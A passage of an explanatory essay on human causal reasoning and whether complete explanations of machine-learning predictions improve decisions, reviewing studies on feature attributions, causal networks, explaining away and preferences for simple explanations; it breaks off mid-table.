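# Human causal reasoning and why complete explanations of machine predictions may not improve decisions

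## What a complete explanation of a prediction is, and why it might not help

Human causal reasoning is the way people work out what caused an event and what would change it. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied it, and it now also matters to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that develops methods for showing people how a computer model reached a prediction. Many of these methods aim to account for everything the model used, but there are reasons to doubt that such an account helps people make better decisions.

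A predictive model is a procedure that takes facts about a case, called "features", and estimates something nobody knows yet, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. In machine learning, a computer adjusts the procedure to make its errors on many past cases as small as possible. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) divides the ways of making a model understandable into two groups. Developers can choose a model simple enough for a person to read, such as a short set of rules, or choose a complicated one and then use a separate technique to explain its output.

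### An invented example

Imagine a hospital with a model that estimates each patient's chance of having to come back. For one patient who has recently gone home, the model's output is 50%. Below that figure the screen shows a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input of a predictive model a number for its share in one prediction. (All the figures are invented.)

| Factor | Percentage points |
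|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 |
| Previous admissions | +14 |
| Age | +6 |
| Kidney function | +5 |
| Number of medicines | +4 |
| Living alone | +3 |
| Weekend discharge | +1 |
| Distance from hospital | -1 |
| Follow-up visit attended | -2 |
| Predicted chance of return | 50 |

The baseline is the model's average output for the hospital's patients. The factors that raise the estimate add 33 points and the two that lower it subtract 3, which accounts for the full difference between the baseline and this patient's estimate.

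Suppose a nurse has time for one home visit this afternoon. If she is choosing between this patient and another whose estimate is 15%, she can decide mostly from the two totals, and the eight lines underneath hardly matter. If she has already decided to visit this patient and wonders what to do there, she needs a little more. This patient takes many medicines and lives alone, so the nurse might check the tablets and find out who does the shopping. Previous admissions are by far the largest entry, but she cannot change them, or the patient's age, or the day of discharge.

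The table is a complete explanation, which lists every factor a model used, or every known cause of an outcome, regardless of the decision at hand. A targeted explanation lists only what bears on that decision. For the nurse planning her visit, that means the medicines and the fact that the patient lives alone. A shorter explanation is not necessarily a targeted one. Cutting the table to its three largest entries would leave previous admissions, age and kidney function, and remove both entries she could use. Even the complete table may omit something relevant, because it covers only the factors the model used, and the hospital may never have recorded whether the patient can read the labels on the bottles.

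### What "explaining a prediction" can mean

A feature attribution is only one kind of explanation. Liao and Varshney, following an earlier classification, describe three kinds. A global explanation gives an overview of how the model behaves across all patients, often through a simpler model that roughly imitates it. An outcome explanation, such as the hospital's table, covers a single prediction. A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would change if the input were different. For example, the model's prediction for the same patient might have been nearer 36% with no previous admissions.

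Users want to know more than why a model made a prediction. Liao and her collaborators interviewed 20 designers about 16 machine learning applications, collected over 50 questions that users ask, and sorted them into nine categories. One category is "Why this prediction?" Others cover why the model did not give a different output, how well it performs, and what data its developers trained it on. A table of contributions answers the "why" question but is not much use for the rest.

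A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" Miller (2018) argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that people nearly always want this kind of explanation. He imagines a program that sorts pictures of small creatures. To explain why it labelled one a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to mention the six legs. Someone who wanted to know why it was a beetle, with no alternative in mind, would also need to be told about the eyes, the wings and the missing sting. A contrastive question therefore takes less information to answer if the explainer knows which alternative the questioner has in mind, but the explainer often has to guess.

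*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) distinguishes explaining a prediction from explaining the decision an organisation makes with it. Suppose the hospital sends a nurse to everyone whose prediction is above 40%, and this patient's is 50%. If simple subtraction is a fair guide, removing the 14 points for previous admissions would lower the prediction to 36%, below the cut-off, while removing any other single entry would leave it at 44% or more. Previous admissions therefore explain the visit in a way that age and kidney function, taken singly, do not, although all three contributed to the prediction.

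The same problem arose in European law when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer demanded to know the logic behind it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not by itself a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, but it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) adds that, in the court's view, a detailed description of every step would also be insufficient. The judges were concerned with a person's ability to understand and challenge a decision. They had no evidence about which explanations help people decide better, so the case shows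 only that a complete explanation may not be intelligible in practice.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

In the model, the number of medicines adds 4 points to the patient's estimate, but this doesn't mean that stopping a medicine would make the patient safer. People who take many medicines tend to be sicker, so the count may raise the estimate only because it is a sign of illness. *FADO* (2026), a paper on learning causal explanations from data, distinguishes predictive attribution, which shows which features a model uses, from causal attribution, which shows which features to intervene on.

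Choosing a more readable model does not remove the difficulty. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) points out that a model fitted to minimise predictive error gives no causal understanding, however transparent it is. Causal understanding requires a causal model, which represents what causes or prevents what. The hospital's table is not a causal model, although it resembles one.

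*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things a person might come to understand: the true answer for each case (whether this patient will in fact return), the model's answer, and the model's error (whether the two differ). Researchers usually derive explanations from the model's answer alone. The paper shows formally that such explanations can improve a person's understanding of what the model will predict, but can improve their understanding of the true answer or the error only if the person brings relevant knowledge or intuition of their own. For example, if the nurse knows that the patient's daughter moved in last week, she can tell from the line "living alone, +3" that the model is using old information, but she could not tell this from the line alone.

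### Three claims that can come apart

The thesis that complete explanations may not improve decisions contains three claims, and the evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

- The selection claim: people reason about causes with a few of them, which they select.
- The mismatch claim: complete explanations do not fit that way of reasoning.
- The decision claim: people who receive complete explanations therefore decide no better.

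Miller's review of over 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences supports the selection claim. He concludes that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event, and that they are adept at picking one or two causes out of many. But selection alone does not produce a mismatch. The nurse may be able to scan all eight rows, pick two and disregard the others.

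The mismatch claim requires evidence that the extra rows hinder people. Miller thinks they do, because complete explanations demand too much mental effort, though he argues mostly from how people explain things to each other. Liao and Varshney make the more guarded claim that full transparency does not guarantee that the recipient can make sense of it all. Dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind, also suggests that a nurse who could work through eight numbers may not stop to do it.

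The claim about decisions could be wrong even where the mismatch is real. A clumsy explanation might still improve the nurse's decision by telling her one fact she did not know. The claim could also be only half right, if decisions do not improve but the reason has nothing to do with how people think about causes. For example, the nurse may have already known everything in the table.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give this last possibility a precise form. Write X for the features of a case, Ŷ for the model's prediction and Z for an explanation that a computer calculates from those two. Let R be the best average score that an ideal reasoner can reach with the information in brackets. Then

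R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has the features and the prediction, because it contains no further information. Such a reasoner knows exactly how records, predictions and outcomes are related. Nurses do not, so a table may help them by doing work they would not manage alone. But if a nurse already has the patient's record open, an explanation can help only by making that record easier to use, and listing more of its contents is no advantage in itself.

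### "Does not help" and "does harm"

Guo and colleagues define the behavioural value of an explanation as people's average score with it minus their average score without it. Their reanalysis of two earlier experiments found positive, zero and negative values. When people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). When people judged whether beer reviews were positive, explanations written by experts changed accuracy by 0 points (-1 to 1), and explanations of both possible labels lowered it by 2 (1 to 3).

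The expert explanations did not help, and the interval is narrow enough to rule out more than a small effect in either direction. The explanations of both labels did a little harm. A study with few participants might report "no significant difference" with an interval from -10 to 10, which would not show whether explanations helped, harmed or made no difference. For the hotel reviews, highlighting words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points (3 to 10), so a gain does not prove that people used the content of the explanation.

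Whether the table harms decisions also depends on what it is compared with. If nurses decide best with a targeted explanation, less well with the table and worst with neither, the table has helped them, but less than the targeted explanation would have.

### What studies measure

Decision accuracy is the share of decisions that match the answer the researchers set as correct, which is usually the truth about the case. *Selective Explanations* (2023), for instance, measures the percentage of reviews that each participant judged correctly. But *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) counts a response as correct when it agrees with the model's prediction, so a participant who learned to repeat the model's mistakes could get a perfect score. That is a reasonable test of whether people understand the model, but it doesn't show whether they would make good decisions about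 patients.

People's accuracy alone does not show how they treat advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance as rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the hospital's model advises on 100 patients and is wrong on 20 of them. A nurse who always follows it will be right on 80, perhaps more than she would be alone, but she will also have accepted all 20 pieces of wrong advice, which is complete overreliance.

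Measured overreliance also depends on how researchers count it. Say a more sceptical nurse ends up agreeing with the model on 12 of its 20 errors. *Selective Explanations* would put her overreliance at 60%, since it counts every decision that matches a wrong prediction. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where the person starts with the correct decision, sees wrong advice and then switches. If the nurse had already made the same mistake on 7 of the 12 before she saw any advice, only 5 cases remain. In the other 7, her first decision already matched the advice, so nobody can tell whether she relied on the model.

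The other common measures, confidence and satisfaction, come from questionnaires. Confidence is how sure people are of their own decisions. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) defines satisfaction with an explanation as how well users feel they understand the system. Researchers can collect these ratings in a minute, but high ratings don't necessarily mean that the explanation worked.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) shows why that is unsafe. In its experiment, 189 people in three equal groups chose the best ages for claiming US Social Security pensions. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the right answers. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefit in the long run. The last group got useful ones, for example that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to increase the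 monthly payments. Everyone then took a ten-scenario test without help. The average error was 2.52 years for the group that had practised with useful explanations, 3.05 for the group given empty ones and 2.87 for the group given none.

People given useful explanations made clearly smaller errors on the test than people given empty ones. Their errors were not statistically significantly different from those of people given no explanation, though they did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the program that gave them, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, and their satisfaction was almost unrelated to their test error. However, people who thought the practice had prepared them well, or that the explanations had helped them understand, tended to make smaller errors. Shymanski and colleagues interpret this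 as people feeling good about a task they were doing well, whichever explanation they had received.

The mismatch can also make a task feel harder. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an earlier study in which more complex causal rules slowed participants and made the task seem harder, but had little effect on their accuracy.

Ratings may be especially misleading for complete explanations. *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, by Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh, starts from the observation that people prefer complex explanations for complex phenomena but make better choices when they get only the information they need. If the same is true for predictions, a hospital that asked its nurses which display they liked best would probably choose the full table, even though a shorter display would help them make better decisions.

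## How people build and use causal models

A nurse who knows that dehydration can make people dizzy can predict that a patient who has stopped drinking will soon feel dizzy. If she finds a patient dizzy, she can reason backwards to dehydration as a possible cause, which psychologists call diagnostic reasoning even outside medicine. She can also act on her knowledge by bringing him a glass of water.

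Knowing only that dehydration and dizziness are associated would be enough to predict dizziness or diagnose dehydration, but not to decide what to do. An association has no direction, so someone who knew nothing else could not work out that steadying a dizzy patient won't treat the dehydration.

Several researchers had claimed that causal learning was only association, like a dog learning to expect food when it hears a bell. Waldmann and Holyoak (1992) tested this claim in three experiments. Participants learned to respond to cues, which the experimenters defined either as possible causes of a shared effect or as possible effects of a shared cause. Participants learned differently under the two definitions, which they would not have done if they had stored only associations. When the cues were possible causes, people gave a cue less credit if another cue already accounted for the outcome.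 Learning from effects to causes did not show the same pattern. This difference makes sense if people use a causal model, since two possible causes of dizziness are alternative explanations, while dehydration can produce two symptoms at once.

### Causal Bayesian networks

Researchers usually judge how well people reason about causes by comparing their estimates with probabilities calculated from a causal Bayesian network. The network combines a causal diagram, in which points stand for variables and arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities that show how likely each variable is given its direct causes. Anyone can use it to calculate the probability of an unknown variable from the known ones. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* calls these networks normative models. The calculated probabilities follow from the axioms of probability, so researchers can measure how much too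 high or too low a person's estimate is.

Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, used three simple networks:

- a chain, where X causes Y and Y causes Z
- a common-cause network, where Y causes both X and Z
- a common-effect network, where X and Z each cause Y.

In a chain, where X causes Y and Y causes Z, or a common-cause network, where Y causes both X and Z, someone who already knows Y learns nothing more about Z from being told X. This follows from a rule called the Markov condition. For example, fire causes smoke, and smoke sets off an alarm. If you see that the hall is full of smoke, hearing that there is a fire should not change your estimate of whether the alarm will go off.

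### Seeing and intervening

Rottman and Hastie's materials also happen to show why the direction of the arrows matters. Their participants studied records of 32 imaginary people, each with a high or low amount of three substances in the body. An effect had a 75% chance of being high when its cause was high, and a 25% chance when its cause was low. With these probabilities, the chain and the common-cause network produce the same 32 records.

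In those records, 10 of the 16 people with a high X also have a high Z. Someone who sees that a new person has a high X should therefore put the chance of a high Z at 10/16, or 62.5%, whichever network is true.

Suppose a doctor gives the person a drug that forces X up. In the chain, the change passes through Y to Z, and the chance of a high Z is again 62.5%. In the common-cause network, X has no influence on anything, so Y stays as it was and the chance of a high Z is 50%, the same as for anybody else. The doctor cannot tell from the records which of these will happen, so she needs to know which way the arrows point.

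To calculate the result of an intervention, one erases every arrow pointing into the variable being changed, because the intervention has replaced that variable's usual causes. For example, the number of medicines in the hospital's table may be only a sign of illness. If a nurse then throws away some of the tablets, one erases the arrow from illness to medicines but keeps the arrow from illness to readmission.

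The psychologists Hagmayer and Sloman proposed viewing decisions as interventions, according to *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020). On this view, someone choosing an action should ask what would happen if they took it, which can differ from what usually accompanies that action.

A person who knows the causal structure still has to choose where to intervene. Psychologists have described people as preferring to intervene on root causes, the variables at the start of a chain. Whether this is wise depends on the goal. In Rottman and Hastie's chain (X → Y → Z), forcing X from low to high raises the chance of a high Z by 25 percentage points, from 37.5% to 62.5%. Forcing Y from low to high raises it by 50 points, from 25% to 75%. Each link is unreliable, so acting further back in the chain has a weaker effect on Z. If only Z matters and both actions are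 equally easy, Y is the better target. Acting on X makes more sense for someone who also wants to change Y, or who can hold Y in place only briefly before X changes it back.

### Explaining away

A common-effect network leads to a less obvious kind of inference. Imagine that dizziness has only two causes, dehydration and too strong a dose of a blood-pressure tablet. Each is present in 20% of patients, independently of the other, and either is enough to make a patient dizzy. Among 100 patients there would be:

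| Dehydrated | Dose too strong | Dizzy | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 16 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 16 |
| No | No | No | 64 |

Before the nurse knows anything about a patient, the probability that he is dehydrated is 0.2. Then she sees that he is dizzy. Of the 36 dizzy patients, 20 are dehydrated, so the probability rises to 20/36, or about 0.56. Next she checks his tablets and finds that the dose is too strong. The dose "explains away" the dizziness, and the probability of dehydration falls back to 0.2, since 4 of the 20 patients with too strong a dose are dehydrated.

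The dizziness was evidence of dehydration only because something had to be causing it. The nurse now knows that the strong dose would have caused it anyway, so she has less reason to suspect dehydration, even though the dose does not prevent it. If she had found that the dose was correct, she could have been certain of dehydration.

How far the probability should fall depends on how strong the causes are and how they combine. Rottman and Hastie point out that when both causes are weak, explaining away should be small. It should not happen at all when the effect needs both causes. For example, a fire needs both a spark and oxygen, so finding oxygen in a burnt room is no reason to doubt that there was a spark.

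### How well people do on small networks

People often reason well about causes. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* cites research in which children's reasoning fits causal models better than associative ones by age four, and experiments in which adults follow many of the norms of causal reasoning when they draw analogies, generalise from examples or sort things into categories. Rottman and Hastie, drawing on their 2014 review of the field, agree that people often make accurate probabilistic inferences about causes.

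*Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier work as showing that people tend to explain away, but less than the causal structure requires. A small adjustment might be reasonable, though, because many experimenters only describe the network in words, and participants who read "X and Z both cause Y" don't learn how strong the causes are.

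Rottman and Hastie designed their experiment to deal with this objection. They recruited 51 undergraduates and showed them each causal diagram and the 32 records, one record at a time. The students then estimated how many of 20 new people would have a high amount of some substance, and earned 8 cents for each correct answer. The substances were real, such as serotonin and dopamine, but the researchers invented the causal links and asked the students to set aside anything they knew about physiology.

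In the common-effect network, each cause was high in half the records. Either cause alone made the effect high half the time, and the effect was never high unless at least one cause was high. The students' average estimates for one cause were as follows.

| What the student knew | Correct probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Effect high, other cause high | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Effect high, other cause unknown | 0.71 | 0.59 |
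| Effect high, other cause low | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Learning that the other cause was high should have lowered the students' estimate by 11 points, but it raised the estimate by 11. In the last row, the effect is high and one cause is low, so the other cause must be high, as it was in all the relevant records. The students estimated the probability of this at only 0.69.

Participants were not just guessing. When they knew nothing about the effect, they correctly treated the two causes as unrelated. Their average estimates were 0.52 and 0.51, close to the right answer of 0.50. In another version of the study, with more extreme probabilities, their answers tracked the probabilities, and their explaining away improved but was still too weak.

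The same students violated the Markov condition. In the chain, the right answer was 0.75 whether the irrelevant variable was high or low, but they averaged 0.78 when it matched and 0.59 when it did not. In the common-cause network, the averages were 0.77 and 0.65. Of the 51 students, 44 leaned in the same direction. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* reports that researchers have found Markov violations in many kinds of experiments, regardless of how participants learn about the network.

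Both errors seem to come from a habit of expecting high amounts to go together. In *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, Rehder and Waldmann call this the "rich-get-richer" principle and regard it as an associative bias. So the associative theory that Waldmann and Holyoak argued against may describe part of what people do, even though it fails as a full account of causal learning.

The Markov violations may be reasonable if students take "high" to mean anything from slightly to extremely raised. If Y is high but Z is low, perhaps Y is only just high, in which case X may be only just high or even low. Knowing Z would then help a student judge X, even when the student already knows that Y is high.

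Rottman and Hastie checked this in a second study, with 50 undergraduates and exact amounts from 0 to 100. The Markov violation appeared again in the common-cause network but was no longer statistically significant in the chain. This time the students did some explaining away. With the effect held fixed, a correct reasoner would lower the estimate for one cause by 0.8 points for every extra point in the other. The students' average reduction was smaller, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.42 points. Five of the 50 lowered their estimates by more than 0.8 points, but about half would have if people were following the rule with some random error.

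*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025) tests a theory of where such errors come from, called the mutation sampler. According to the theory, people imagine a few possible cases and notice what happens in them, rather than calculating probabilities. They start from a simple case, in which everything is present or everything is absent, and change one detail at a time. With enough imagined cases, the starting point would stop mattering, but people stop early, so too many of their cases have everything present or everything absent. In a common-cause problem, the theory reproduces the pattern in people's answers, which rise when the other effect is present and fall when it is absent.

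If this theory is right, a person can have the correct causal diagram in mind and still give the wrong answer, because working out what follows from the diagram is a separate step. Even if a hospital gave its nurses a perfect diagram, they could still make mistakes when reasoning from it.

### Predicting and diagnosing

People also make different mistakes depending on the direction in which they reason. Suppose a cause produces an effect with probability *w*, and other causes between them produce it with probability *a*, independently. If the cause is present, then

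P(effect | cause) = *w* + *a* − *wa*.

The last term avoids double-counting cases in which both would have produced the effect. If *w* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.75, the answer is 0.85. Someone who considered only the given cause would say 0.4, less than half the correct figure.

Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010), in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether people make this mistake. In the first of three experiments, 265 mental health practitioners answered questions about a case. One group predicted how likely a woman with depression was to be lethargic, and the other judged how likely a lethargic woman was to have depression. A day later, both groups answered again after being told that no other causes of lethargy were present.

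Ruling out other causes should make an effect less likely, because it then has fewer ways to happen. It should make a suspected cause more likely, because it has no rivals. The second and third experiments asked students similar questions about people's goals and about things passing from one party to another, for example from a mother to her baby. The average ratings were:

| Topic and scale | Predicting, other causes possible | Predicting, other causes ruled out | Diagnosing, other causes possible | Diagnosing, other causes ruled out |
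|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (1 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Goals (0 to 100) | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
| Transmission (0 to 100) | 74.7 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 93.9 |

The predictions hardly changed in any of the experiments, while the diagnoses changed clearly and in the right direction. The practitioners' professional training did not seem to help. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people predict by imagining how the named cause would produce the effect, so nothing prompts them to think of other causes. Diagnosing means asking whether this cause or another was responsible, which brings the alternatives to mind.

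Perhaps participants understood "How likely is she to be lethargic?" to mean "lethargic because of her depression". If so, they gave sensible answers to a different question. Fernbach and colleagues tried to word their questions to prevent this reading and think it unlikely, but accept that it is possible.

When people neglect other causes, a single true and relevant fact can make their judgement worse. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* describes a study about the 2010 elections to the US House of Representatives. Some participants learned that a newspaper had endorsed a single Republican candidate, which is weak evidence that the party would win the House. They were less willing to gamble on a Republican victory than people who had received no evidence. Apparently the endorsement led them to overlook better reasons for expecting a victory.

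The experiments in *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* make forgetting a less likely explanation for why people ignore relevant variables. Participants learned about invented categories, such as a type of star whose high density gives it many planets. In the first experiment, they ignored relevant variables even though they could see the causal diagram while they answered and the researchers had told them how often the effect occurred without the main cause. When a later experiment stated whether the other causes were present or absent in the particular case, people's judgements came close to the correct ones.

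Naming a possible cause did not get people to use it, but telling them whether it was present helped. This complicates the view that explanations should simply be shorter. The hospital's table similarly records that a patient lives alone, which a nurse making a prediction might not otherwise have considered.

Diagnostic reasoning can also go wrong. Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2016) let participants search for the information they would need to solve a diagnostic problem, and most did not look for information about the alternative hypothesis without prompting. Fernbach and colleagues had asked participants for a judgement without having them search for information. People may consider rival causes that come easily to mind but not look for evidence about them.

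The good diagnoses in Fernbach and colleagues' experiments are partly consistent with the poor explaining away in Rottman and Hastie's. Rottman and Hastie's students, like the mental health practitioners, gave a higher estimate for a cause when its rival was absent (0.69) than when they knew nothing about the rival (0.59). This increase was in the right direction, though too small. The students' estimates moved in the wrong direction only when the rival was present, a case that Fernbach and colleagues did not ask about.

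### What the small networks leave out

Most of these experiments deliberately use systems that nobody has an opinion about. Zheng and colleagues list typical examples, such as fictional aliens, made-up diseases, "blicket detectors" (boxes that light up when certain objects touch them) and, in a study by Lagnado and Sloman, computer viruses. The networks are also small. Rottman and Hastie used three variables, and the invented stars had four features.

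Researchers have good reasons to use unfamiliar systems in experiments. If participants have no beliefs about the system, the researcher controls everything they know about it and can calculate the correct answer. With a real illness, a participant whose estimate differs from the researcher's may be reasoning badly or reasoning well from different beliefs. Fernbach and colleagues did ask about familiar subjects, including depression, but they asked participants to judge likelihoods, not to choose a treatment.

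Zheng and colleagues point out that when earlier researchers did study decisions, they usually asked people to make a choice within the model, such as which variable to change to switch on another. In everyday decisions, a person who has learned that carbohydrates raise blood glucose also has to work out which dishes on a restaurant menu contain them, and fit the new fact in with years of beliefs about food. Someone could therefore reason well about three invented substances but make poor use of a diagram about diet, where they already have opinions, or of a diagram with twenty arrows instead of two.

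## How people choose a few causes and judge an explanation

Suppose the patient in the hospital's table comes back in July, badly dehydrated. He takes tablets that make him urinate more, he has weak kidneys, the weather has been hot, and his daughter, who usually visits every day, is on holiday. His return also has countless other causes, including that the ambulance worked and that he was born. People usually explain an event like this with only one or two of its causes, and according to Miller, biases influence which ones they choose.

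### Narrowing the list

The causes people choose depend largely on the comparison they have in mind. One person might wonder why this man came back to hospital when the man in the next bed, who went home the same day with the same tablets, did not. Another might wonder why he came back this week rather than last week.

| Cause | Why him, rather than the other man? | Why this week, rather than last week? |
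|---|---|---|
| Tablets | Both men take them | He took them last week too |
| Hot weather | Both men were in it | Last week was cool |
| Weak kidneys | Only he has them | He had them last week too |
| Daughter away | The other man's wife was at home | She visited every day last week |

A cause that is the same on both sides of a comparison cannot explain the difference. The two men differ in their kidneys and the daughter's absence, and the two weeks differ in the weather and the daughter's absence. The tablets are the same in both comparisons, so they explain neither difference, even though the heat might not have harmed him without them.

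A feature attribution also contains a comparison, though users may not notice it. The hospital's table starts from the average patient, so it explains why the prediction for this patient is 50% rather than 20%. A nurse comparing him with the man in the next bed would need different numbers.

The weather and the daughter's absence could both still explain why he came back this week. Miller's review discusses how unusualness, timing, controllability and social norms influence which events people imagine happening differently. Hot weather is normal in July and nobody can prevent it. The daughter's holiday broke a daily routine, and she could have asked someone else to check on him. Most people would probably name the holiday as the cause, even if the heat did him more harm.

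People also leave out causes that the listener already knows. Miller describes explaining as part of a conversation, in which explainers base what they say on what they think the other person already believes. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, use the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation to argue that explaining something listeners already understand may wrongly suggest to them that they don't understand it. The daughter knows that it was hot and that she was away, and a doctor who told her so might seem to be reproaching her. But she may not know that her father's tablets make hot weather dangerous, so the doctor should mention the tablets, which neither comparison picked out.

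Telling her that patients like her father often come back would be true but unsatisfying. According to Miller, a statistical generalisation does not satisfy people unless the explainer also says what causes the pattern. This is a problem for feature attributions, because the relationships a predictive model learns from past cases are statistical.

### Why unusual causes stand out

People single out unusual causes even when nobody is to blame for them. A fire that starts when a spark lands on a curtain needs both the spark and the oxygen in the air, but people say the spark caused it. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) gives a formal account of why.

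They suggest that people judge a cause by imagining other ways things could have gone, and that normal events come to mind more often than abnormal ones. Sometimes people imagine the cause absent, keep everything else as it was, and check whether the effect disappears. At other times they imagine the cause present, let the other causes vary, and check whether the effect still happens. The strength of cause C is the share of imagined cases that pass the check:

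strength(C) = P(C absent) × N + P(C present) × S.

N is the probability that removing C prevents the effect, and S is the probability that the effect happens when C is present and the other causes vary. Suppose sparks are present 5% of the time and oxygen 99%. Removing either would have prevented this fire, so N is 1 for both.

- Spark: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.99 ≈ 1.00
- Oxygen: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06

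When people judge what caused a fire in a room, they nearly always imagine the room without a spark, in which case there would be no fire. They hardly ever imagine it without oxygen, so they mostly check whether oxygen is enough to start a fire, and it usually isn't.

In *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, Icard and Knobe (2016) count an event as abnormal if it is rare or breaks a rule. When an outcome requires two people to act and one breaks a rule by acting, people regard the rule-breaker as more of a cause and the other person as less of one. The formula gives the same result, because S for the person who kept the rule depends on how readily people imagine the rule-breaker acting.

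The formula also predicts that the more common cause will seem stronger when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose a dizzy patient is dehydrated and has taken too strong a dose, and either alone would have made him dizzy. Without the dehydration, he would still be dizzy from the dose, so N is 0. Dehydration always causes dizziness in this example, so S is 1, and its strength is P(C present). If 20% of patients are dehydrated and 5% have too strong a dose, the dehydration scores 0.20 and the dose 0.05. Icard and colleagues call this effect "abnormal deflation" and found it in people's judgements in two studies. This finding is better evidence for the account than its fit with effects that researchers already knew about.

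Many experiments on normality use stories about people who break rules, so participants who call someone "the cause" may partly mean that the person deserves blame. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, add that researchers often neglect what the people in these stories knew when they acted. Blame can't be the whole explanation, though, because people also single out causes that can't be blamed, such as the spark that starts a fire.

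The account predicts that a nurse will notice whatever is unusual about the hospital's patient. That may not be the largest entry in the table, or one she can do anything about.

### One cause or two

People also judge explanations that others give them. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) tested whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Her participants, students at an elite university, played doctors on the planet Zorg. Their patient, an alien named Treda, had sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When the students did not know how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome as the most satisfying explanation, rather than Morad's disease and a Humel infection together.

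This choice was sensible because, if all three diseases are about equally rare, an alien is more likely to have one of them than two. Lombrozo therefore ran a second experiment, in which 144 students also read how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. In a third, 108 students watched slides of 75 aliens being tested for each disease and had to work out the frequencies themselves. The table gives the share who chose the single disease.

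| Odds, one disease to two | Read the frequencies | Watched the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

The students did respond to the odds, but about two in five still chose the single disease when the pair was ten times as likely. Lombrozo calculates that the students who read the frequencies behaved as if they had first assumed the simpler explanation was about four times as likely as the other (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6) and then adjusted for the frequencies roughly correctly.

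Suppose disease A affects 1% of patients and causes two symptoms. Diseases B and C each affect 20% of patients, independently, and each causes a different one of these symptoms. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have A and 400 (20% of 20%) have both B and C, so the two-disease explanation is four times as likely for a patient with both symptoms. But if people start out favoring the single disease by a factor of four, the two factors cancel out, and about half of a group like Lombrozo's would choose it.

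Most of the students knew how to do the calculation. On a separate joint probability problem, 69% were correct, and these students were hardly more likely than the others to choose the two diseases. Giving students the result helped. In a fourth experiment, with odds of 2 to 3, students who also read how many aliens had each pair of diseases chose the single disease 17% of the time, compared with 61% in the earlier experiment. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one helped much less, and 46% still chose the single disease. So a longer description improved people's judgement, because the added numbers let them compare the two explanations directly.

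Choosing the simple explanation may also have changed what people remembered. In the experiment with the slides, 5 of the 75 aliens, or 7%, had the disease that caused both symptoms. When the odds were 1 to 2, students who chose this disease as the explanation estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair of diseases estimated 8%. Lombrozo thinks it unlikely that the overestimate came first and led students to choose the single disease, because the overestimates appeared only where the single disease was a poor choice.

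Preferring simple explanations can be sensible. Lombrozo points out that a complicated hypothesis can fit chance features of one data set and then predict new cases badly, which is why statisticians often penalise complexity. In a later review, Lombrozo says that explanatory preferences can help people discover broad patterns but can also lead them into systematic errors.

### Ignoring what is absent

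The explanation "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome" could mean that she has no other disease, or it could leave open whether she has others. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suspected that people reason as if other causes were left open even when the explanation rules them out, and they tested this in three studies with 982 people in total.

In the first study, 291 adults read about old museum clocks that run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems. Worn gears only make the clocks run slow, and a winding malfunction only makes them skip hours. Participants compared two explanations: the clock had misplaced spring-plugs but neither of the other faults, or it had worn gears and a winding malfunction but no misplaced spring-plugs. Sometimes each fault occurred in 20% of clocks, and sometimes in 80%.

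| Each fault occurs in | Spring-plugs only | Gears and winding only |
|---|---|---|
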